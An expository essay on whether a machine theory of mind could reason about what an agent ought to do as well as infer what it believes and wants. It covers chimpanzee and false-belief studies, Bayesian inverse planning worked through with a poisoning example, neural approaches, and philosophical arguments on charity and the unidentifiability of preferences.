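# Epistemic and Normative Theory of Mind: Can a Model of Other Minds Reason About What an Agent Ought to Do?

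## The distinction between modelling minds and judging actions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to an agent, and to use them to explain or predict the agent's behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in apes, children and adults since the late 1970s, and computer scientists now build models that have part of this ability and estimate what an agent believes and wants from what it does. Whether such a model could also work out what the agent ought to do is a separate question.

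An epistemic theory of mind, as the term is used here, is a model of what other agents believe, want and intend. This is a loose use of "epistemic", which strictly concerns knowledge and belief, and desires are neither. A normative theory of mind would also address what an agent ought to do. The two labels are convenient but are not an established pair of terms, and "normative theory of mind" could mean at least three different things.

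Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that, for example, hung too high or lay outside the bars. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah inferred that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment alone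 could not rule out other explanations, such as her familiarity with similar sequences of events.

When an agent's beliefs are true, an observer can often predict what the agent will do just by looking at the world. The false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, prevents this by giving the agent a false belief. In the standard version, as *Moral reasoning* (Tsoi and Young, 2018) describes it, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a kitchen cupboard, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child has to say where Maxi will search. Children of about four choose the cupboard, while younger children typically choose the drawer, where the chocolate is. However, Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments in which the psychologist William Fabricius added a third container that was empty throughout. Young children then chose Maxi's original container half the time and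 the extra empty one the other half, which suggests that they expected Maxi to search in the wrong place without grasping what he believed. Fabricius concluded that the two-container version does not test theory of mind at all. That is a strong conclusion, but his result does show that a child can reach the right answer by a simpler rule than attributing a belief.

Definitions of theory of mind for machines also emphasise prediction and explanation. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) requires a machine to predict other agents' behaviour and intentions and to explain why they behave as they do. A program that only extrapolates a pedestrian's path does not meet this requirement. The paper's motivation mentions moral judgement only briefly, as something a machine theory of mind might help with.

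Yet the question of what an agent ought to do was part of the subject from the start. Premack and Woodruff noticed that when Sarah picked the photograph of the man stepping onto a box, she could have been answering what he would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do. They filmed the same problems with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer Keith and an acquaintance they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection, and added photographs of failures and mishaps. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith but only twice out of eight for Bill. So her choices depended on who the actor was, and perhaps on what she wanted to happen to him. Nothing in the results shows that she was answering "should", and Premack and Woodruff admitted that they could not tell from their tests which question she was answering. Anyone who scores a computer model only on whether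 it picks the expected answer has the same problem.

### What Grace will do, and what she ought to do

Grace puts white powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, but it is poison. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used this case and others like it in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* to study how an agent's beliefs affect other people's moral judgments.

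Suppose an observer sees Grace just before she acts and knows what the powder is. If the observer considers only the powder and assumes that Grace is fond of her friend, they will predict that she leaves it alone, which is the younger child's mistake about Maxi. If they instead attribute to Grace the belief that the powder is sugar and the desire to give her friend a sweet drink, they will predict that she stirs it in. This prediction rests on facts about Grace's mind, and her behaviour will confirm or refute it.

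Grace and the people around her also have beliefs about what she ought to do. Grace presumably believes that sweetening a friend's coffee is permissible, perhaps even kind. Her neighbours may believe that nobody should poison anybody, and that one should check an unfamiliar powder before serving it. These are normative beliefs, meaning beliefs that an act is required, permitted or forbidden. They are about right and wrong, but whether somebody holds them is an ordinary fact, which an observer could establish by asking the neighbours or watching whom they blame. The observer could report these beliefs accurately even while thinking them all wicked.

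It is much less clear what would settle the question of what Grace ought to do. One person will say that she ought to leave the powder alone because it will kill her friend, another that she may do what seems harmless given everything she knows, and a third that she ought to check. They could agree completely about what Grace believes and wants, and about what the neighbours think, and still disagree about what she ought to do. Each is making a normative judgement, which is a verdict of one's own rather than a report of someone else's. Suppose the neighbours hold that an accidental poisoner deserves the same punishment as a murderer. A perfect model of their minds would reproduce that view, but whether Grace deserves the punishment would still be open.

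What an agent ought to do may still be a fact about minds. Some philosophers think it ultimately depends on what people want or would agree to. *Normativity* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2024) lists among the core theoretical controversies whether the "ought" of norms reduces to some "is" about the preferences and dispositions of agents and societies. But anyone who believes in such a reduction has to argue for it, because the ability to read minds doesn't establish it.

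### Names for the contrast

Philosophers often draw this line between descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe about right and wrong, and prescriptive or normative ethics, which concerns what is right and wrong. The word "morality" is also used in both senses. *The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a descriptive sense, which covers codes of conduct that a society puts forward or an individual accepts, from a normative one. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* entry, the normative sense refers to what is actually good or bad, and the descriptive sense to what people judge to be good or bad.

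Social psychologists use a different pair of terms that is easy to confuse with this one. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, meaning what most people do, from injunctive norms, meaning what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. In Grace's office, most people might sweeten a colleague's coffee without asking, even though most of them disapprove of the habit. An injunctive norm in this sense is a fact about approval that a survey could measure, although the word "injunctive" suggests obligation. Both kinds of norm are therefore descriptive in the philosophers' sense, and measuring them would not establish whether one ought to ask before adding sugar.

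In the broader sense that philosophers and psychologists share, a norm is a standard that makes an act required, permitted or forbidden in a context. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out, for example, that hitting someone may be fine in a boxing match but not in daily life. They also separate normative expectations, about what people should do, from statistical ones, about what people will do. Observers respond differently when each kind fails. If Grace always takes the stairs and one day takes the lift, an observer revises the prediction. But if she breaks a promise, an observer finds fault with her, even if they predicted she would break it.

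### More than one kind of "ought"

"Ought" does not always carry a moral sense. Schmidt and Rakoczy list moral norms, which deal with justice, well-being and rights, alongside norms of instrumental rationality, conventional norms such as those of traffic and games, norms for expressing emotion, and epistemic norms for inference and belief. Three of these are easy to confuse when discussing an agent's mind.

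The "ought" of instrumental rationality concerns what an agent should do given her aims. In a variant of the story, Grace wants her friend dead and believes that the powder is poison. Instrumentally, she should stir it in, and if she absent-mindedly left it on the counter, she would be failing by her own standards. Morally, she should not stir it in. Premack and Woodruff wondered whether Sarah was choosing what the man "should" do, and the natural reading of that "should" is instrumental. He should step onto the box because he wants the bananas. A model that infers aims and beliefs is well placed to give this kind of advice, and can do so excellently even when the aim is monstrous.

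Norms for belief concern what an agent should believe given her evidence. If Grace took the powder from a bowl marked "sugar" on a café table, she should believe that it is sugar, and her belief is reasonable although it is false. She should not believe this if she scooped the powder out of an unmarked jar in a laboratory. The word "epistemic" can mislead here because an epistemic theory of mind models what Grace *does* believe, whereas an epistemic norm is a standard for what she *should* believe, and somebody could get one right and the other wrong. Both matter in cases of negligence, where the moral verdict on Grace depends on whether she had good grounds for her mistaken belief.

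### Three things a normative theory of mind might do

With these distinctions in hand, "normative theory of mind" can stand for any of three tasks.

The most modest task is to attribute normative beliefs, which means working out what other people take to be required, permitted or forbidden. This is ordinary theory of mind applied to beliefs about norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) studies normative competence, the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and to follow them. In its experiments, a language model joins other models that discuss exam questions and obey a hidden rule, which may be as arbitrary as writing "brimble" in place of "because". When the newcomer breaks the rule, the others withhold their reasoning and reply only "No response." One component added to the newcomer, a "Theory of Mind Normative Module", keeps a running estimate of what each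 of the others believes the norm to be and edits the newcomer's messages to fit. This module could work flawlessly without any assessment of whether "brimble" is a good rule. The newcomer goes one step beyond attribution because it also acts on the norm, but its reason is instrumental, since compliance gets it better answers.

A more ambitious task is to take the beliefs and intentions that the model infers and judge the agent's action by a standard that somebody supplies. The powder case has four versions, depending on what Grace believes and what the powder is, and Tsoi and Young give the usual names for them. The table compares two simple standards. One counts an act as wrong if the agent believes it will harm someone, and the other if it actually does.

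| Grace believes it is | The powder is | Usual name | Verdict by belief | Verdict by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | sugar | neutral act | permissible | permissible |
| sugar | poison | accidental harm | permissible | wrong |
| poison | sugar | attempted harm | wrong | permissible |
| poison | poison | intentional harm | wrong | wrong |

Filling in the belief column requires theory of mind, because the observer has to know what Grace thinks the powder is. An observer who misreads her will wrongly condemn or excuse her. Premack and Woodruff planned to test a similar judgment, asking whether a chimpanzee would distinguish a trainer "guilty by intent" from one "guilty by ignorance". Both trainers would give the animal bad advice about where food was hidden, but only the first would know where it was. Still, every verdict in the table has the form "wrong according to this standard",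 and the standard came from outside the model.

The remaining task is to decide whether Grace should be assessed by her belief, by the outcome, or by whether she took reasonable care. The choice matters in the accidental and attempted cases, where the table's two columns differ. Knowing more about Grace's mind will not settle it, since the table already assumes that the observer knows what she believes. Knowing what other people think will not settle it either without further argument. Most adults weigh belief more heavily than outcome, but this does not show that they are right to do so. That conclusion requires a bridge principle, a premise that links facts, such as what people want or accept, to a conclusion about what ought to be done. One example is "The correct standard is the one that most people would accept on reflection." Anyone who accepts this principle can leave much of the remaining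 work to a sufficiently good model of minds, while others will treat the model only as a very good guide to what people think.

Researchers sometimes group the two tasks together. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes moral evaluation among the "social reasoning" tests it uses to look for a counterpart of the brain's theory-of-mind network in language models. One test is about whether an agent believes or doubts something, given what the agent has perceived. In another, a man lets a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, and "immoral" is scored as the correct continuation. This grouping may be sensible for comparing models with brains, but a system can answer correctly by predicting what most people would say, applying a rule it has picked up, or assessing the conduct on its merits, and the score does not distinguish between these.

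Developmental psychology offers the nearest precedent for a normative theory of mind. *Including Deontic Reasoning as Fundamental to Theory of Mind* (2008) argues that the field had portrayed behaviour as purely self-directed and neglected deontic reasoning, which is reasoning about obligation and permission. It holds that children's understanding of persons inseparably combines self-directed and deontic considerations from early on. Drawing on two experiments, Clément, Bernard and Kaufmann (2011) argue instead, in *Social cognition is not reducible to theory of mind*, that children can use rules to predict what others will do without reasoning about their minds. For example, one can expect drivers to stop at a red light without considering what they believe. The disagreement is about how people understand and predict one another, and neither position requires the rules to be correct.

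### Where the objections apply

The main objections to a normative theory of mind apply to different parts of it. Some philosophers argue that nobody can attribute beliefs and desires to an agent without assuming that it mostly thinks and acts as it rationally should. If they are right, even ordinary mind reading depends on norms, but these are norms of rationality, not moral ones. David Hume's doubt that an "ought" can follow from premises containing only an "is" applies to judging standards. It does not apply to attributing normative beliefs, which yields only facts about what people think, or to applying a standard, which already has an "ought" among its premises.

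The people being modelled may be morally mistaken. This is not a problem as long as the model only reports their views, since a mistaken belief is still a belief that someone holds. It becomes a serious problem with norm adoption, when a system uses other people's norms to guide its own judgement and action. When a language model produces the sentence "Grace did nothing wrong", the wording does not show whether this is a prediction of what people would say, the result of a standard its developers supplied, or the model's own judgement.

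## How a model infers beliefs and desires from behaviour

An observer who knows what Grace believes and wants can easily predict what she will do with the white powder. More often, the observer sees her stir it into her friend's coffee and must infer what she believed and wanted. More than one explanation fits, since she may have meant to sweeten the coffee or to poison it. The most fully worked-out method for choosing between such explanations is Bayesian theory of mind, a model that infers beliefs and desires by finding those that would make the observed behaviour most likely for a roughly rational agent.

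### From mental states to actions, and back

The model starts with a planner, a program that takes a belief and a desire and computes how likely someone with both would be to take each available action. It gives every action an expected utility, which is a number for how well the person would expect the action to serve her desires, given her beliefs, minus the effort it costs. An ideally rational person would always choose the action with the highest expected utility. People are less reliable than that, so the planner turns utilities into probabilities with the softmax rule:

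P(action | belief, desire) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(a))

Here U is the expected utility, the sum runs over every action a available to the person, and β sets how consistently she picks the best one. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always takes the best option. Suppose Grace can only add the powder or leave it out, and adding it is better by 2.2 units from her point of view. She adds it with probability 0.9 if β is 1, and about 0.99 if β is 2.

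The observer, however, knows the action and wants the mental states. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, reverses the direction:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(belief) and P(desire) are priors, the probabilities the observer gave each belief and desire before seeing the action. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each combination of belief and desire after seeing the action. The observer works out the right-hand side for every combination, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. A combination gets a high posterior if it was plausible beforehand and would have made the action likely.

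*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared inferring goals from behaviour to vision, which people often describe as inverse graphics. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, and the visual system works back from the image to the scene. The paper's model worked back from movements to goals, but it did not infer beliefs, because it assumed that the agent could see everything relevant and was right about it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together.

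*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a fuller version. It adds two steps before the action, modelling what the agent can see from where she stands and how a rational agent would revise her beliefs on seeing it. In Grace's case, these steps cover whether she could see the label on the jar and what she concluded from it. The example below combines both steps into a single number, the probability that she believes the powder is poison, given the label.

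### The powder case in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 2% chance that Grace wants to harm her friend and a 98% chance that she wants to please. The chance that she adds the powder is 0.9 if she wants to please and believes it is sugar, or if she wants to harm and believes it is poison. If she wants to please but believes it is poison, she would add it only by accident, so the chance is 0.01. If she wants to harm but believes it is sugar, adding it wouldn't help her plan, but she might do it to seem friendly, so the chance is 0.3.

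The powder comes from a jar. If the jar is labelled "sugar", the observer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that Grace believes the contents are poison, perhaps because she knows something about the jar. If it is labelled "toxic", the chance is 0.95. The table gives the probability of each combination before and after the observer sees her add the powder.

| Grace wants to | and believes it is | "Sugar" jar, before | "Sugar" jar, after | "Toxic" jar, before | "Toxic" jar, after |
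|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | sugar | 88.2% | 99.0% | 4.9% | 62.3% |
| please | poison | 9.8% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 13.1% |
| harm | sugar | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| harm | poison | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 24.1% |

To get the bottom right-hand figure, we multiply 0.02 (she wants to harm), 0.95 (she believes it is poison) and 0.9 (she then adds it), which gives 0.0171. The four products for the "toxic" jar add up to 0.0708, and 0.0171 is about 24% of that.

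The same action leaves the observer almost certain of Grace's innocence in one case and seriously worried in the other. Even with the "toxic" jar, the most likely explanation is that she meant well and thought the powder was sugar, perhaps because she never looked at the label. Seeing her add the powder also lowers the observer's probability that she thought it was poison from 95% to about 37%, because a well-meaning person with that belief would hardly ever have added it.

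Belief and desire were independent before the act, but now they are linked. If the observer learned that Grace thought it was poison, the chance that she wanted to harm her friend would rise to about 65%, whereas if she thought it was sugar, that chance would fall below 1%. The model has to infer beliefs and desires jointly because an observer who settled on a desire first and then looked for a matching belief would miss this dependence.

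The result also depends heavily on the priors. If the observer had started with a 0.2% chance of malice instead of 2%, the probability of the poisoning explanation would be about 3% instead of 24%. The right prior for a stranger in an office kitchen is hard to determine. One response would be to use a set of probability distributions and report the range of answers. Cuzzolin notes that researchers elsewhere in machine learning already represent uncertainty this way but that nobody has yet applied it to theory of mind.

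### What the output leaves out

This calculation gives a probability for each of four states of mind, without judging any of them right or wrong. In the model, "wants to harm" is only a desire that would make certain actions likely, though it may sound like an accusation. Similarly, *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses inverse planning to infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another, for example in getting up a hill. Most people approve of helping more than hindering, but the model can distinguish the two without that preference.

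A modeller could add the hypothesis that Grace wants to obey a rule against serving unfamiliar powders, but its probability would still only describe her motives. To reach a verdict from the 24%, someone has to supply a standard for judging her, including how sure of her motive one must be. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) accordingly treats moral evaluation as a separate task from predicting what people will do and planning how to influence them, although the same model of minds can serve all three.

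Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe their planning formalism as "normative" because it specifies how a rational agent should choose, but this is "should" only in the instrumental sense.

### How closely the model matches human observers

In the 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues told participants they were watching members of an intelligent alien species. Each alien was a dot that moved through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. In the first experiment, the animation paused along the way and sixteen people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. If the dot went round the wall, people thought B less likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The planner gives the same result because it assigns a low probability to an agent with that goal taking the long way round.

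The best version of the model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 in the three experiments, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a crude rule, that the dot is after whatever it last moved towards, did nearly as well in the first two, at 0.96 and 0.91. The cases where the model and the rule disagree are better evidence for the model. When a dot had gone round the gap and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The inverse-planning models predicted this, while the crude rule predicted about equal ratings.

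The best version of the model also differed between experiments. In the first two, it allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, and in the third it allowed a fixed goal with a stop before it. Someone has to choose which kinds of goal the model allows, and the fit depends on that choice.

The 2017 study also tested how people infer beliefs. A student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had falsely believed that the Mexican truck, which was absent, was behind the building. The model's inferences matched theirs because this desire and belief would make the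 extra walk reasonable.

Across 73 scenarios of this kind, the model's estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. A version that assumed the student's beliefs were always true could not predict the belief ratings at all, and its correlation for desires fell to 0.72. A version that ignored the effort of walking did similarly badly. So leaving beliefs out also makes the model worse at inferring desires, which fits the link between the two in the powder example.

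A rule of thumb that went straight from movements to ratings came closer to matching the full model. With ten weights fitted to the participants' own answers, it predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, scoring 0.77, but scored only 0.62 for desires. The gap was clearer in a second experiment, where 176 people could not see where the food carts were and had to work it out from the path of someone who could. The full model scored 0.91 and a refitted rule of thumb scored 0.61.

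There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers generated 78 scenarios for the first experiment and dropped five from the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way. That is reasonable for studying how people interpret sensible behaviour, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle someone confused or impulsive. More importantly, the model was judged by how well it agreed with human observers. The student was a triangle on a screen, so it had no actual beliefs to recover. If people tend to see others as more rational than they are, as Baker and colleagues think possible, a model that matches them will repeat the mistake. A close match with human judgments would therefore be some evidence of what an onlooker would conclude about Grace, and weaker evidence of what was in her mind.

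### Where beliefs come from

In the food-truck model, an agent's beliefs come from prior knowledge and from what the agent can see. People also get beliefs from labels, rumours and friends, and they trust some of these more than others. Gurney and Marsella (2026) make this central to their account in *The Theory of Mind Utility*. They hold that to infer what someone believes, one has to reconstruct what she encountered, in what order, from whom and with what credibility.

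Their example is a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, will believe that it holds chocolate. But if a trusted friend has already told her that it holds popcorn and to ignore the label, she will believe the friend. Similarly, suppose a colleague told Grace last week that the "toxic" label on the powder is a joke to keep people away from the good sugar. Then 0.95 is far too high a probability that she believes the powder is poison. In the Bayesian example, the modeller would have to notice this and change the number, whereas the Theory of Mind Utility can represent the colleague's remark and Grace's trust in him.

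Gurney and Marsella represent a person's situation as a graph. Its nodes are people and states of affairs, and its links are attitudes such as belief, trust, intention and desire, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Their procedure generates one candidate graph at a time, scores how well it explains the behaviour, and stops when confidence is high enough or it reaches an effort limit. It returns the best candidate with a confidence value, and keeps no distribution over the alternatives.

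That makes the confidence value easy to misread. In the version Gurney and Marsella implemented, confidence after scoring several candidates with fits f₁, f₂, … is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)… . Suppose "wants to please, believes it is sugar" and "wants to harm, believes it is poison" each explain Grace's act with a score of 0.9. If the procedure scores both, its confidence is 0.99, yet the scores give no reason to prefer either explanation. As Gurney and Marsella acknowledge, high confidence means that the behaviour makes sense, and the returned explanation may still have equally good rivals. The Bayesian posterior is more informative for deciding whether to suspect someone of poisoning.

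Unlike the four-row table, the graph distinguishes having a false belief from having no belief. Someone with a false belief has a link to the wrong state of affairs, while someone who has never encountered the relevant information has no link. Grace may have reached for the jar without wondering what was in it, which is different from believing that it held sugar. That difference may matter a good deal when judging whether she was careless.

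Gurney and Marsella include no norms in their list of attitudes, though the list is open-ended and could include normative beliefs. The theory is also at an early stage. It does not specify how to generate and score the candidates, and the accompanying program shows that the definitions fit together.

### Programs, trained networks and language models

Cuzzolin's formal definition is broad enough to cover all of these designs. An observer learns to map agents and their environments to models, and each model maps an environment to a collection of "insights" about the agent. An insight may be an intention, an emotional state, a likely next decision or an explanation of something the agent has done, and it may take the form of a probability distribution, a set or a vector. The definition comes with eight principles, for example that the observer should keep learning throughout its life and seek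 new evidence when several explanations remain. None of the principles concerns norms, and all the examples of insights are states of the agent or things the agent will do.

Belief-desire-intention programs are among the older designs. They build on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work from the 1980s, which treats an intention as a plan the agent has committed to, distinct from her beliefs and desires. Cuzzolin mentions several programming languages for such agents, including Jack, Jadex and 2APL. Programmers normally use them to make an agent act, but an observer can use the same structure to describe somebody else. A program might record that Grace believes the powder is sugar, desires to please her friend and intends to stir it in. It typically outputs a definite list like this, without the probabilities of the Bayesian model.

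Norms are distinct from beliefs, desires and intentions, but they are easy to add to a program made of explicit rules. Cuzzolin refers to virtual agents that combine rules for social norms with a simulation of what other agents believe and want. In such a system, a programmer has written the norm, and one can point to the line that contains it.

Neural networks learn the connection between behaviour and mental states from examples, without a hand-written planner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between this approach and Bayesian modelling. Bayesian models represent beliefs and desires explicitly, but someone must specify in advance how the world works and how people act in it. ToMnet, an influential neural network from 2018, learns from behaviour alone, but it represents an agent as a string of numbers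 in which nobody can find the belief and change it.

Inferring beliefs matters to anyone who wants to influence people as well as predict them. Ho and colleagues point out that an observer could pass a food-truck version of the false-belief task with the rule "when he wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck". The rule correctly predicts where the man will go, but it doesn't show how to get him to go somewhere else. To work that out, the observer has to know that he goes there because of where he believes the truck is, and that changing this belief would change where he goes.

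Doering and colleagues therefore built a network with separate outputs for beliefs and desires, and made it predict the agent's goal from these outputs and the route so far. They trained it on simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may falsely believe that some of the destinations are closed. The network receives earlier routes by the same pedestrian and the first part of the current one. Halfway along the route, the network's top prediction of the destination was right 36% of the time, against 35% for a Bayesian model whose formula already included the pedestrians' habit of taking nearly the shortest path. By the end of the route, the Bayesian model was right 93% of the time, against 56% for the network.

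The separate outputs let the researchers replace a pedestrian's inferred desire to attend a class with a desire for food, and the predicted destinations shifted towards places to eat, as intended. The belief output was weaker. About 76% of its entries were right, but no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so a network that always output "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time. Unlike such a network, this one did find some false beliefs, but its F1 score for them, which combines how many it found with how many of its "closed" outputs were correct, was only 33%. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of goal prediction by no more than about one percentage point. The experiment shows that one can build an editable belief into a network, but it gives much weaker evidence that the network can infer that belief well.

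Training also required the true beliefs and desires of every pedestrian, which the researchers had only because they had created the pedestrians. Cuzzolin objects to this kind of training because nobody has such labels for real people. Doering and colleagues accept that the labels do not exist outside simulations, but argue that without them one cannot distinguish a network that infers mental states from one that has merely learned something correlated with them. Both points seem right, so the method's value for real human behaviour is still unknown.

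The pedestrian network has variables for a pedestrian's destination, route, preferences and beliefs about which places are open, but none for norms. If a pedestrian stayed out of a building because the rules forbade entry, the network could only attribute this to a dislike of the place or a belief that it was closed.

Asked about Grace, a language model can write that she thinks the powder is sugar, give a probability if asked, and explain its answer. Early results on false-belief stories were promising, but in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could defeat the models of the time. In cases like Sam's, some of them relied on the label and ignored the trusted friend. Cuzzolin reports that most researchers have been sceptical of theory of mind in language models, although that literature includes tests of systems as old as GPT-4o, from 2024, which are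 much weaker than current ones. Doering and colleagues object that, however well it scores, an ordinary language model has no belief variable for Grace that one could change to see how the prediction changes. Some researchers combine the two approaches. In one system that Cuzzolin describes, a language model translates sentences about what people believe into a formal language, and a Bayesian model of rational action and perception then evaluates them.

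Of these designs, language models are exposed to norms the most, because the text they learn from is full of praise, blame, rules and excuses. But their designers don't include a dedicated variable for either norms or beliefs.

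## Whether attributing beliefs and desires already relies on norms

Few of these designs have a variable for what an agent ought to do, but they may still rely on norms to infer beliefs and desires. Bayesian theory of mind, for example, assumes that Grace is roughly rational. This assumption is a prediction about her, but it is also a standard of good choice that she could fail to meet. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that attributing mental states always depends on some such standard, though the standards they have in mind differ widely and few are moral.

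### Charity and the intentional stance

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) how anyone could understand a speaker without already knowing her language or her beliefs. Suppose Grace speaks an unknown language and says "zab" whenever she looks at the white powder. An interpreter who knew that she took it for sugar could guess that "zab" means sugar, and one who knew what the word meant could tell what she believed, but the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and looks for the translation that makes them so. Without this assumption, "zab" might just as well mean "snow", with Grace wrong about the powder and her surroundings, and listening to her for longer would not settle which reading is right.

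The principle of charity allows for mistaken beliefs. Grace can be wrong about what is in the jar because she is right about much else, including that it is a jar and that people drink coffee. But Davidson thought that if a creature's supposed beliefs mostly contradicted one another and the evidence, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs.

Daniel Dennett turned a similar idea into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes an observer who decides to treat something as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its needs. The observer then predicts that it will act on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can often anticipate its next move by looking for the best one, without knowing anything about the program.

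One objection is that people are not rational enough for this to work. In 1981, Stephen Stich gave the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over the wrong change. We understand him easily, although he does not believe what he ought to about the sum. Richard Grandy had proposed a weaker principle in 1973, that we should assume other people's beliefs and desires are related to each other much as our own are, including our typical errors. An observer who follows Grandy relies less on what the boy ought to think and more on what people like him tend to think. Still, we can only understand what he did as a mistake if we assume he was trying to give the right change, so some assumption of rationality remains. Baker and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they left out the food-truck scenarios that did not fit a rational agent.

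Even if Davidson and Dennett are right, the norms their view requires are norms of rationality, and Grace meets them when she deliberately poisons her friend. She is easy to interpret because her beliefs are true and her action serves her aim, and it would misapply the principle of charity to conclude that she must have meant well.

Attributing to an agent the desires it ought to have need not involve morality. Dennett mainly had basic desires in mind, such as survival, food and the avoidance of pain. Davidson went further and argued, for example in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), that an interpreter can identify what someone values only against a background of shared values. That may well be true, but the murderous Grace could share almost all of the interpreter's values. She likes good coffee, wants to stay out of prison and is fond of her cat. Shared values may also be wrong, and two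 slave owners could still use theirs to interpret each other perfectly well.

### When the same behaviour fits opposite desires

Interpreters need an assumption about rationality because behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a number for how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. Together these produce a policy, which is what she would do in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would not help. The observer has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

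Suppose Grace always puts sugar in Fatima's coffee, because Fatima likes it, and never in Tom's, because he doesn't. At least three descriptions fit.

| Grace's planner | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | sugar for Fatima, none for Tom |
| picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | sugar for Fatima, none for Tom |
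| follows fixed habits and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | sugar for Fatima, none for Tom |

If the planner picks the highest reward, Grace wants her friends to enjoy their coffee and acts sensibly. If it picks the lowest, she wants to ruin their coffee and is so irrational that she fails every time. If she follows fixed habits, she may want anything or nothing, since any numbers in that row would produce the same behaviour.

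The Bayesian model has the same problem. The softmax rule multiplies β by utility, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. Grace is as likely to add the powder when β is 1 and adding it is better for her by 2.2 units as when β is −1 and adding it is worse for her by 2.2 units. The model infers that she wants to add it only because its designers assumed that β is positive.

Someone who tried to help Grace using the wrong description could do exactly what she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the gap between how well a policy does and how well the best policy would have done. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible. A helper who can't rule out any reward function therefore has no safe way to help.

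### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the idea that Grace is trying to ruin the coffee and always failing, however contrived it seems. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits Grace must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Each description in the table is just the policy plus a few lines of code. The first row, for example, adds a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, along with an instruction to pick the highest reward. All three descriptions are therefore about as simple as any description that fits her can be.

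The first row looks sensible here only because the example contains no mistakes. If Grace absent-mindedly sugared Tom's coffee one morning, the same recipe would imply that she wanted to. A realistic description has to separate what Grace wants from her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer. For instance, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people are willing to pay for something, a bias known as anchoring. The description would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

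Even when a planner and a reward function describe a person realistically, reversing the signs in both takes very little extra code and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. We therefore cannot tell what the person wants from the exact opposite by favouring simpler descriptions.

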